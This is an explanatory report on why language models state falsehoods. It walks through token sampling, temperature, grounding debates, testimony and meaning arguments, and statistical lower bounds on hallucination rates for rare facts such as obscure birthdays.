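# Sampling without grounding: why generative models state falsehoods and how to make their factual claims reliable

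## How a generative model produces a statement by sampling

A generative model is a computer program that makes new text, images or sound by drawing at random from a probability distribution it has learned from examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are generative models of text. They usually answer questions about well-known subjects correctly, but when asked about something obscure they may give an equally fluent answer that is false, such as a wrong date or the title of a dissertation nobody wrote. The same procedure produces both kinds of answer, and no step in it checks the answer against the world. How reliable such answers are depends on how the procedure works and on what people build around it.

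### One question, one token at a time

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows a question like "What is the capital of France?", typed into a chat window, through eight steps from the keyboard to the finished answer. The application first puts its own instructions before the question, such as to answer concisely. Software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The textbook gives the example of a German title whose 12 words make 27 tokens.

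Each token has an index number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces that number with an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Training has adjusted these lists so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The lists then pass through the layers of a neural network, and each layer recomputes the list at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. Researchers call the recomputed lists hidden states. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position, which contains the information the network has extracted from the whole prompt for that prediction.

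To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix. As the textbook chapter *Transformers* explains, this gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the hidden state has 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.97, about 97 in 100 draws will give "Paris".

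The program adds the drawn token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text to get new scores and probabilities, from which it draws the next token. The loop stops when the program draws a special token that marks the end of the response. A one-word answer takes two or three rounds, and a page of prose takes several hundred. Newer models use the same loop to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Many chatbots also search the web first, and the program adds the results to the text the network reads before the next draw.

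The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each next token. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The network picks up facts as a by-product, because they help it predict text. For example, having stored the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote the book helps a great deal in predicting the words after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. But the penalty measures only agreement with the text, so a false sentence in the training data affects the network in the same way as a true one. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, using sample instructions with good responses, rankings of rival answers,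 and problems whose solutions a program can check.

### Softmax and temperature

Write z_i for the score of token i and T for a setting called the temperature. The probability of token i is then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the probabilities are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, so the exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72, and the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At temperature 2, the probabilities flatten to 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the top word has probability 0.44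 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1, while at temperature 100 all four words have probability 0.25.

Temperature divides every token's score by the same positive number, which never changes their order. It therefore affects how often the model samples a token other than its top choice, but not whether the top choice is true. If a wrong token has the highest score, lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent.

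The token probabilities always add up to 1. Even a model with no relevant information must therefore distribute all of the probability among tokens, and sampling will return one of them.

Decoding is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. It gives the same output for the same input, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the text is generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling can produce weird sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that they turn up fairly often. Most systems use a rule between these two. Whether a better rule would also make the answers more truthful is a separate question.

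### Latent spaces in image models and language models

People sometimes describe generative AI as "sampling from latent space". A latent representation is the list of numbers in which a model encodes its input, and the latent space is the set of all such lists. The description is literally correct for one family of image models, variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from that list. Training also pushes the lists toward a simple bell-shaped distribution. To make a new picture, the program draws one list from that distribution and decodes it, so a single draw determines most of what the picture will show.

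A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to pictures during training. It then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Many diffusion systems work on compressed latent versions of pictures because this takes much less computation than working on the pixels.

Every hidden state in a language model is a latent representation, but the model doesn't draw its whole answer from a single latent point. It samples one token at a time and computes new hidden states after each one. Researchers have also tried building text models that sample in a latent space instead. *Latent Normalizing Flows for Discrete Sequences* (2019) describes an early attempt, a variational autoencoder for sentences, in which the decoder predicted each word so well from the words before it that the latent point held little information about the sentence. *Autoregressivity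 in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) moves the sequence into a latent space with some success on medium-sized collections of text, but it calls itself a feasibility study and notes that language models still rely almost exclusively on generating text token by token. Some image generators also work token by token. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) describes how they compute a final hidden state, apply a softmax over a vocabulary, and produce one token after another.

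A sampled sentence that gives someone's birthday makes a claim that can be false. Most sampled pictures make no such claim, so an image model that draws a face belonging to nobody is working as intended.

### A capital and a birthday

The question about France contrasts with one about an obscure person's date of birth. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They asked on three separate occasions in May 2025 and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

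Country capitals appear often in training text, so after the question about France, most of the probability goes to one answer. A little-known person's birthday may appear once or not at all. A model with no information about the date would give each month a probability of about 1/12 and, once the month is in the text, each day about 1/30. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every date gets roughly 1/365. (Real distributions are surely less even.) Sampling still returns one date. If the model produces "July", it goes on to complete a well-formed date in July, and the reader sees "3 July", which looks as definite as "Paris". The probabilities of the two answers might be 0.97 and 0.003, but neither number appears in the text.

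Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They write that models rarely get country capitals wrong, whereas each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. They also give a theorem that explains why models do so badly on facts that appear only once in the training data, and say that such errors have become much rarer since the early models. DeepSeek-V3 is old by now, and a current chatbot might well look the date up or decline to answer, but sampling itself still works the same way.

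### Hallucination, grounding and the other terms

The usual word for a false birthday like this is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Other definitions are broader. Pozo Ramos's *hallucination*, a glossary entry for programmers, also includes unsupported statements, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that a model has fabricated "without a reliable grounding basis". The definitions differ on lucky guesses, such as when the uninformed model in the example above gives the correct birthday, about once in 365 tries. That answer isn't a hallucination under OpenAI's definition, but it arguably is under the broader ones, since nothing supports it. This report uses "hallucination" in the narrower sense, to mean a plausible false statement that a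 model produces as if it were fact, because that keeps whether a statement is false separate from whether it has support.

Engineers and philosophers use the word "grounding" differently. Engineers mean a link between an output and the thing it is about, such as a retrieved document, a measurement or a computer check. A birthday that a chatbot copies from an official register is grounded in this sense, but one produced by the sampling loop alone is not. Philosophers mean whatever gives symbols their meaning, such as what connects the word "Paris" with the city. It might matter here that language models train mostly on text, and Jurafsky and Martin remark that contact with the real world, or with pictures, can make models more powerful. Words can be grounded in the philosophers' sense even when a statement that uses them is not grounded in the engineers' sense. For example, someone who has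 lived in Paris for years knows what "Paris" refers to but can still get a neighbour's birthday wrong.

Errors also come in two kinds, depending on what the output conflicts with. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a source that the user or the system has given the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies hallucinations this way and counts plain contradiction of established knowledge as the most common kind. If the model is given a personnel file that puts a birthday on 12 October and it answers 12 November, the answer is unfaithful. If the file is wrong and the model copies it correctly, the answer is faithful but false. Older papers use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, roughly for those that contradict the input and those that go beyond it, though definitions vary by author.

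A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns, or the confidence it states, match how often it is right. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the standard example that 80% of answers with 80% confidence should be correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single answer can't show it. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated but wrong 364 times out of 365. This would do little harm if readers saw the 1/365, but they see the wording instead, and Jurafsky and Martin note that models use words like "definitely" even for wrong answers.

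The honest response to the birthday question would be to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". In the generation loop, an abstention is a string of tokens with its own probability, like any other answer. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the calendar. Each date then gets less than 0.002, so "I don't know" is by far the most likely single answer, but the model will still produce a date about 70% of the time.

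Sampling several times also separates errors that vary between samples, as with July, June and January, from errors that recur in nearly every sample. If training had put most of the probability for Australia's capital on Sydney, a common mistake among people, the model would answer "Sydney" almost every time, and the agreement would look like knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, and that methods that look for disagreement between answers can miss consistent errors. Pesaranghader and Li make the stronger claim that measures of a model's uncertainty fail completely when its probability has a sharp peak on the wrong answer.

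Many errors fall between the two. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered sometimes 2 and sometimes 3, although the correct answer is 1.

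## Does lack of contact with the world make a model's claims unreliable?

A language model trained only on text has never seen Paris or been to a birthday party, and many critics conclude that nobody should trust its answers about either. They often describe the model as wandering through a latent space and putting whatever it finds there into words, with nothing to tie its position in that space to the world. This description has no single author and doesn't quite fit the way a language model samples text token by token, but the critics' worry doesn't depend on it.

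Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2023). On his account, a prompt starts a dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents steers it, and people call it a hallucination only when it turns out to be false. He is right about the mechanism, because the same loop writes "Paris" and "3 July". But the two answers can still differ in how likely they are to be wrong, and Karpathy didn't claim otherwise. He wrote that the dream usually ends up somewhere useful.

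*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, goes further and argues that even the true sentences a language model produces are true by accident, because the design leaves out any relation between words and things. If so, a model that correctly answers "Paris" 97 times in 100 is right by luck each time. The claim rests on an older argument about meaning.

### The dictionary, the octopus and the passive model

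The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the symbols inside a computer program could have a meaning of their own, and not just one that people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to other unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought that someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they bring experience of the world with them. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses. Someone who can recognize a horse by sight has linked the word to the animal without relying on a definition, and can then learn further words from descriptions.

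Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He saw neural networks as a good candidate for learning the link between names and things, but the networks he had in mind would work on sensory input, whereas a language model gets text.

Thirty years later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Specifically, the relation pairs each expression with the intentions a speaker can use it to convey, and to understand an expression is to recover the intention. They argue that because training text contains expressions but no intentions, no amount of it could teach a system which intentions go with which expressions. One of their examples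 of a sentence whose intention concerns the world outside language is a question about a birth date, "When was Malala Yousafzai born?"

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similar messages. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the islander's request.

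Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the story as a forecast. It counts less against the argument, which concerns systems trained on form alone, because developers now also train chatbots on human ratings, checked solutions and often pictures. Bender and Koller accepted that additions like these could supply some meaning. They thought even program code could do so, if it included tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and the developers had equipped the model to interpret those tests.

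It is hard to say what result would refute the argument in "Climbing towards NLU". The paper considers programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without matched translations. It grants that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict its conclusion, but suggests the result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The paper also cites Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television and don't learn German from it. This is decent evidence about children, but the comparison doesn't carry over very well to language models, which do learn German grammar from text.

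Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. Their thesis is about meaning, so it can't explain why models state false birthdays unless we add a further argument.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that genuine understanding requires constant testing through action. They start from the theory that brains are generative models too. An animal's model has to predict and control what the animal will sense when it moves, so every movement tests the model. For example, someone who misjudges the height of a step finds out at once. They describe the models learned by generative AI systems as "passive" because these models don't have to control the results of any action.

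For steps and hot pans this is convincing. It matters less for capitals and birthdays, because nobody discovers a stranger's date of birth by moving around and noticing what happens. People ask, or they look it up. What does carry over is the missing correction, since nothing in pretraining tests whether the man was really born in July. (A chatbot that can run a search or a program is no longer entirely passive.)

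### From text statistics to truth

Put together, the case against relying on a language model runs roughly like this:

1. What the model writes depends only on the statistics of its training text, on the prompt and on chance.
2. Those statistics could be exactly the same whether a given claim is true or false.
3. If the output would be the same either way, it can't track whether the claim is true.
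4. So the output can't track truth, and when it is true, that is luck.

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) comes closest to proving that lack of contact with the world makes a model's claims unreliable. Let R(y) be the state of the world that a sentence y describes, and let V₀ assign 1 to states that obtain and 0 to all others. The paper calls a model factual if V₀(R(y)) = 1 for every sentence y it produces. The model's output y is the most likely string given its training text and the prompt, and that calculation doesn't use V₀.

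Any output y is true in one possible world and false in another. The model has no information about which world is actual, so it writes y in both. The actual world could be the one in which y is false, so the most likely sentence can still be false (Theorem 4.5). Theorem 4.6 extends this to a training text that contains only true sentences. The model can still produce a sentence that isn't in the text, and two worlds can agree on everything in the text but differ on whether that sentence is true.

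The proof is valid but establishes little. It takes "factual" to mean never wrong, a standard that no encyclopedia meets. Bouyamourn states that the result shows only that models can always hallucinate, not that they always do. The proof also doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. A historian can't observe the French Revolution, and it is always possible to describe a world with the same archives but different events. Theorem 4.5 is therefore no better a reason to distrust a chatbot about the capital of France than to distrust the historian. Bouyamourn's remedy is to print only sentences that paraphrase a checked body of evidence and otherwise print "I don't know", which limits the system to what someone has verified.

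The claim that a model's output depends only on its training text, the prompt and chance is fair for a model fresh from pretraining. It is less accurate for a finished chatbot, because post-training and web search also affect the output.

The real trouble is the word "could" in the claim that the statistics could be the same either way. Bouyamourn's proof shows that this is logically possible. The argument needs something much stronger, namely that the text really would have been the same. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, makes the gap visible:

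odds of the claim given the text = odds before × P(text if true) / P(text if false)

The theorem requires only that P(text if false) is above zero. The text would carry no information about the claim if the fraction P(text if true) / P(text if false) equaled 1. For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, the fraction is very large. If the French government sat in Lyon, journalists, mapmakers and embassies would have written different sentences, and a model trained on them would give a different answer. For a birthday that no document mentions, the fraction is 1, and someone who had read the entire training text would still have only a 1 in 365 chance of naming the day.

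In between, a little evidence can go a long way. Suppose one web page gives the birthday, and pages of that kind are right nine times out of ten, with their errors spread evenly over the other 364 dates. For the date on the page, the fraction is 0.9 / (0.1/364), or 3,276. The odds before were 1 to 364, so the odds afterwards are 9 to 1. A careful reader has gone from 1 in 365 to 9 in 10 on the strength of one page. (Whether a model retains what it has met only once is a separate problem, and the number of such facts helps to predict its errors.)

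The argument holds only for facts, such as obscure birthdays, where the text would have been the same even if the fact had been different. It therefore doesn't show that language models' claims are unreliable in general.

### Text as testimony

The main reply to the critics is that training text is testimony on a huge scale. Testimony is the philosophers' term for the word of others, spoken or written. Most people who know the capital of Mongolia have never been there and know it only through testimony. People even know their own birthdays this way, since nobody remembers being born. Training text likewise exists because people saw things, or heard about them from others who had, and wrote them down. Bouyamourn concedes something close to this in a footnote, writing that encyclopedia authors have essentially already done the perceiving and turned its results into text.

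Media theorists have a related disagreement about whether a model's words refer to our world. M. Beatrice Fazi holds that a language model builds a coherent internal world that doesn't refer to ours. Shane Denson responds in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. He doubts that it makes sense to speak of a separate world at all, and argues that a model's words are about the same world everybody else talks about. Ordinary practice supports Denson's view. When a model gives a man's birthday as "3 July", people mark it wrong because the real man was born in autumn, and they couldn't do that if the answer were about a separate world.

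A true output is not an accident when the model gets the answer right nearly every time and would have answered differently if the facts, and with them the training text, had been different. *What Large Language Models Know* calls true outputs accidents because the models have no mechanism for seeking or validating truth. That is a fair description of the bare sampling loop, and someone who thinks knowledge requires checking can reasonably deny that the loop produces knowledge.

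The reply from testimony holds only if the fact was recorded in text and the answer derives from that text. The obscure birthday was never recorded. Very obvious facts can also be missing from text, because people don't bother to write them down. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are much more common than the phrase "four-legged dogs".

A model's claims can also be wrong because the world changed after its training text was written. If France moved its capital tomorrow, a model trained last year would still answer "Paris" with the same high probability, and asking it ten times would not reveal the error. Even when the training text includes a change, older text may outweigh it. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy preprint, cites an analysis in which large text collections from before 2020 usually contained far more statements that Pluto is the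 ninth planet than that it is a dwarf planet.

Widespread misconceptions are worse, because the testimony exists but is false. The same preprint cites evidence that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print much more often than its correction. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often claims appear in text, which is a poor measure of how well supported they are. A thousand pages that copy a wrong date from a single page add no independent evidence for it, but they can count as a thousand separate sources in training.

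The model's probabilities depend on the prompt as well as on frequency in the training text, so a question phrased like an encyclopedia entry may get a better answer than one phrased like a rumour. A prompt can also make a false answer more likely. Bouyamourn points out that with some prompts and training texts, the most likely sentence may be that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election, which Joe Biden won.

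A model can also state falsehoods even if every document it was trained on is correct. It generates new sentences that resemble those in its training text, and, as Bouyamourn puts it, "similarity does not entail synonymy". "His birthday is 3 July" can be false even though it closely resembles thousands of true sentences about other men. *Language Without Propositions* distinguishes this fault from bad training text and attributes it to the lack of any internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false. The paper takes the idea from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that these models contain only blends of things that tend to occur together, and nothing that corresponds to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France.

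This is a plausible account of invented birthdays, but it looks too strong as a general claim. Models answer the question about France consistently, and researchers have found internal signals that help tell known answers from invented ones.

### Do the words refer to anything?

The dispute about meaning has gone on separately, mostly among philosophers. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. When a model produces the same sentence, they argue, there is no fact about which of the two it means.

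Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence about models is mistaken. They write that "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat is meant. That is true of the embedding a token starts with, but not of the hidden states that follow. *What Large Language Models Know*, though critical of the models, says that these hidden states distinguish the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still answer that distinguishing two uses of a word isn't the same as intending one of them, and this seems right.

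The best-known reply comes from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye recount. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved the result. She has still clearly said something about Peano, because getting the name from people who use it for him is enough. A language model gets its words from text in which people had long used them to refer to things, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its words can refer as well.

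Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark hasn't borrowed the emperor's name in this sense. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that they see no clear argument either way on whether models can have it.

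Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's puzzle for systems that compute with vectors. Their proposed answer is that post-training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, even if the model has no camera or body.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "3 July" is a meaningful answer about a real man, but it is still false. Lucy's case itself uses a false sentence to show that reference survives error. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the outputs are meaningless, but both accept that people gain knowledge from them. The reader supplies the meaning, as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail that happened to spell one, and chooses the interpretation that makes the answer useful. For example, if the question was which mammals can fly, the reader takes "bat" in the reply to mean the animal.

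We can't learn about bats from the ant's trail because nothing connects its shape with bats. A model is a better source because it learned from text written by people who had seen bats or read about them. Something can be informative even if it has no meaning in any language. For example, we can tell a tree's age from its rings.

In another thought experiment that works the same way, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the training text came from speakers of English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, training would produce the same weights and the model would give the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. That may be right, but if speakers of English* mostly wrote what was true in their own language, the model's answers about familiar matters would mostly be true in English*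 too. So someone can decide whether to rely on an answer without settling the question of meaning.

### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit or guess

People also continue to disagree about what to call the false answers. The choice is partly a matter of taste, but each name suggests a cause, and people tend to look for a fix that addresses that cause.

*Language Without Propositions* uses the word "hallucination" only because it is customary, and objects that it suggests a system that perceives things and has misperceived one of them. The word also makes the fault sound like a rare malfunction. The blog post *Worth Reading* (2026) calls it a marketing masterstroke, since people aren't usually responsible for their hallucinations. Misperception can't explain every false claim, because better input would then fix them all. Better input helps with copied misconceptions, but not with a birthday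 that nobody wrote down.

In neurology, confabulation is when patients fill gaps in their memory with invented stories and believe them. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, prefer this word, and one quotes a definition of it as "honest lying". The word implies that the cause is failed recall, which fits the birthday example quite well, because the model produces fluent detail where it has stored nothing. Another reader suspects that people confabulate out of a need to make sense of their own past. If so, the likeness is superficial, since a language model presumably has no such need.

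The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Philosophers who apply the term to chatbots attribute the bullshit to the purpose of the whole system, which is to produce convincing text, and they count its true answers as bullshit as well as its false ones. *Language Without Propositions* argues that a model differs importantly from a human bullshitter, who understands truth and could respect it, because the model's indifference comes from its design.

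The word fits pretraining, but it applies less well to post-training that rewards correct answers. It also does little to help someone judge which of two answers is more reliable, because it describes "Paris" and "3 July" equally well.

Alexander's own proposal, from 2026, is "shameless guesses". As *Worth Reading* summarizes it, training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize incorrect ones, so a model answers like a student in an exam where wrong answers lose no marks. On this view, the incentive causes the problem, so the scoring should change. One reader, who sets zoology exams, gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes off 0.3 for a wrong one. A random guess at a birthday would then lose about 0.3 points on average, so leaving the question blank is better. Without the penalty, the guess would gain an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than a blank answer would earn.

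Another reader objects that a model in pretraining doesn't guess single tokens, and that pretraining does penalize errors. This is correct, so Alexander's explanation applies to post-training rather than to the whole training process. Alexander apparently wrote in a comment that an earlier draft had a second explanation, based on the confabulation seen in Wernicke's, a brain disorder. He dropped it because he couldn't see how training would encourage such errors.

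"Guess" is probably the best of these names for the birthday error, because the answer changes from one attempt to the next. It is a bad name for a repeated error such as giving "Sydney" as Australia's capital, where the model isn't filling in missing information and may have learned a mistake that people often wrote.

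## Why learning from text leaves errors on rare facts

Counting how often facts appear in the training text helps predict which of a model's answers are likely to be guesses. If a large share of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least roughly that share of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from a rule that a model can learn, from arbitrary facts, which don't. For example, it is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention her lunch, a model can't infer what she ate from the rest of the text. The same is true of most birthdays.

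Kalai and Vempala study a deliberately favourable setting in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the world never changes. Any errors that remain can't come from bad data.

### Counting what the text leaves out

The count relies on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%.

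To see why, suppose one sighting is removed from the notebook. It would be new to someone who had only the other 999 exactly when its species appears once in the full notebook, which is true of 50 of the 1,000 sightings. The next bird is to the full notebook almost what each sighting is to the other 999, so the probability that its species is new is about 5%. Statisticians call the true probability of meeting something new the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee that, with 99% probability, the estimate from a million observations is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass.

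Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of those are about people whose birthdays it states only once. If we drew more birthday statements from the same sources, roughly 20% would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A model can only guess these birthdays, and will be wrong 364 times in 365.

The 20 million people who appear once matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the text. A model won't necessarily get those 20 million wrong, and one with a perfect memory would get them all right.

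Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of facts, H is the number of false statements of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. For facts like the tuna sandwich, H is enormous and the third term hardly matters. But for birthdays F/H is 1/364, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound becomes useless. The later version fixes this.

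### Telling valid statements from errors

Kalai and colleagues published the more general version in *Nature* in April 2026. It covers questions as well as free writing, and it allows the model to answer "I don't know". Its main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise also causes errors in a model's writing.

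All plausible statements fall into either a set V of valid ones or a set E of errors. A statement x has probability p(x) in the training text, and the model produces it with probability q(x). The training text contains no errors, so p is zero on E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E.

Recognition is a test that Kalai and colleagues call the "is it valid?" problem. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training text. The other half are errors, and every error is equally likely to come up. To use the language model as a classifier, we accept a statement as valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise reject it. (This threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all of its probability evenly over the errors.) Write err_iiv for the share of test items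 that this classifier gets wrong. Theorem 1 is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

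The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier errs by accepting false statements. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the classifier rejects. If these make up a share m of the training text, they make up m/2 of the test, which doubles to m. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of about m to everything below the threshold, with δ allowing for any difference. Very little of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the theorem.

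### Four models and one birthday

For example, if the source of the training text always gives one person's birthday correctly, and "I don't know" counts as valid, then V has two members, E has 364, and |V|/|E| is about 0.005.

| Model's answer | Actual error rate | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 365 dates, all equally likely | 0.997 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Always "3 July" (wrong) | 1 | 1.003 | 1 | below 0 |
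| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 1 | below 0 |
| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0 |

The bound is almost exact for the model that guesses evenly. The model that always answers "3 July" is always wrong, yet its bound is low because the model is so badly calibrated that δ cancels the other terms. A low bound is therefore no reason to trust a model.

Errors come from calibration together with finite training text, since no training method can produce the right date for an unmentioned person except by luck. Calibration alone doesn't make errors unavoidable, because a perfect model is calibrated and never hallucinates. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates either, though it can't recognise the right date. The bound doesn't apply to it because it is miscalibrated, giving all its probability to an answer that the source never gives. Kalai and colleagues mention both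 cases.

A real model is probably calibrated in this sense after pretraining. Suppose a model gives its high-probability statements a total probability of 0.7, but they make up only 0.6 of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the average pretraining penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty under this kind of scaling, so δ must be about zero once training reaches a minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability would be calibrated in this sense, so the requirement is weak.

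Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. They see this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations.

### From one birthday to 20% of them

To get a rate for a whole class of facts, Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers. The training text has N question-and-answer pairs, some of which may be abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99% probability,

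err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Training can't depend on the answer to a question that the text never answers, so the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats that answer as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever the classifier does with such a question, it will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling this error rate gives the full missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

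With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. This makes precise the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound drops quickly for smaller collections. It is under 8% with a million statements, and with 10,000 it no longer guarantees any errors, although the model presumably still makes them.

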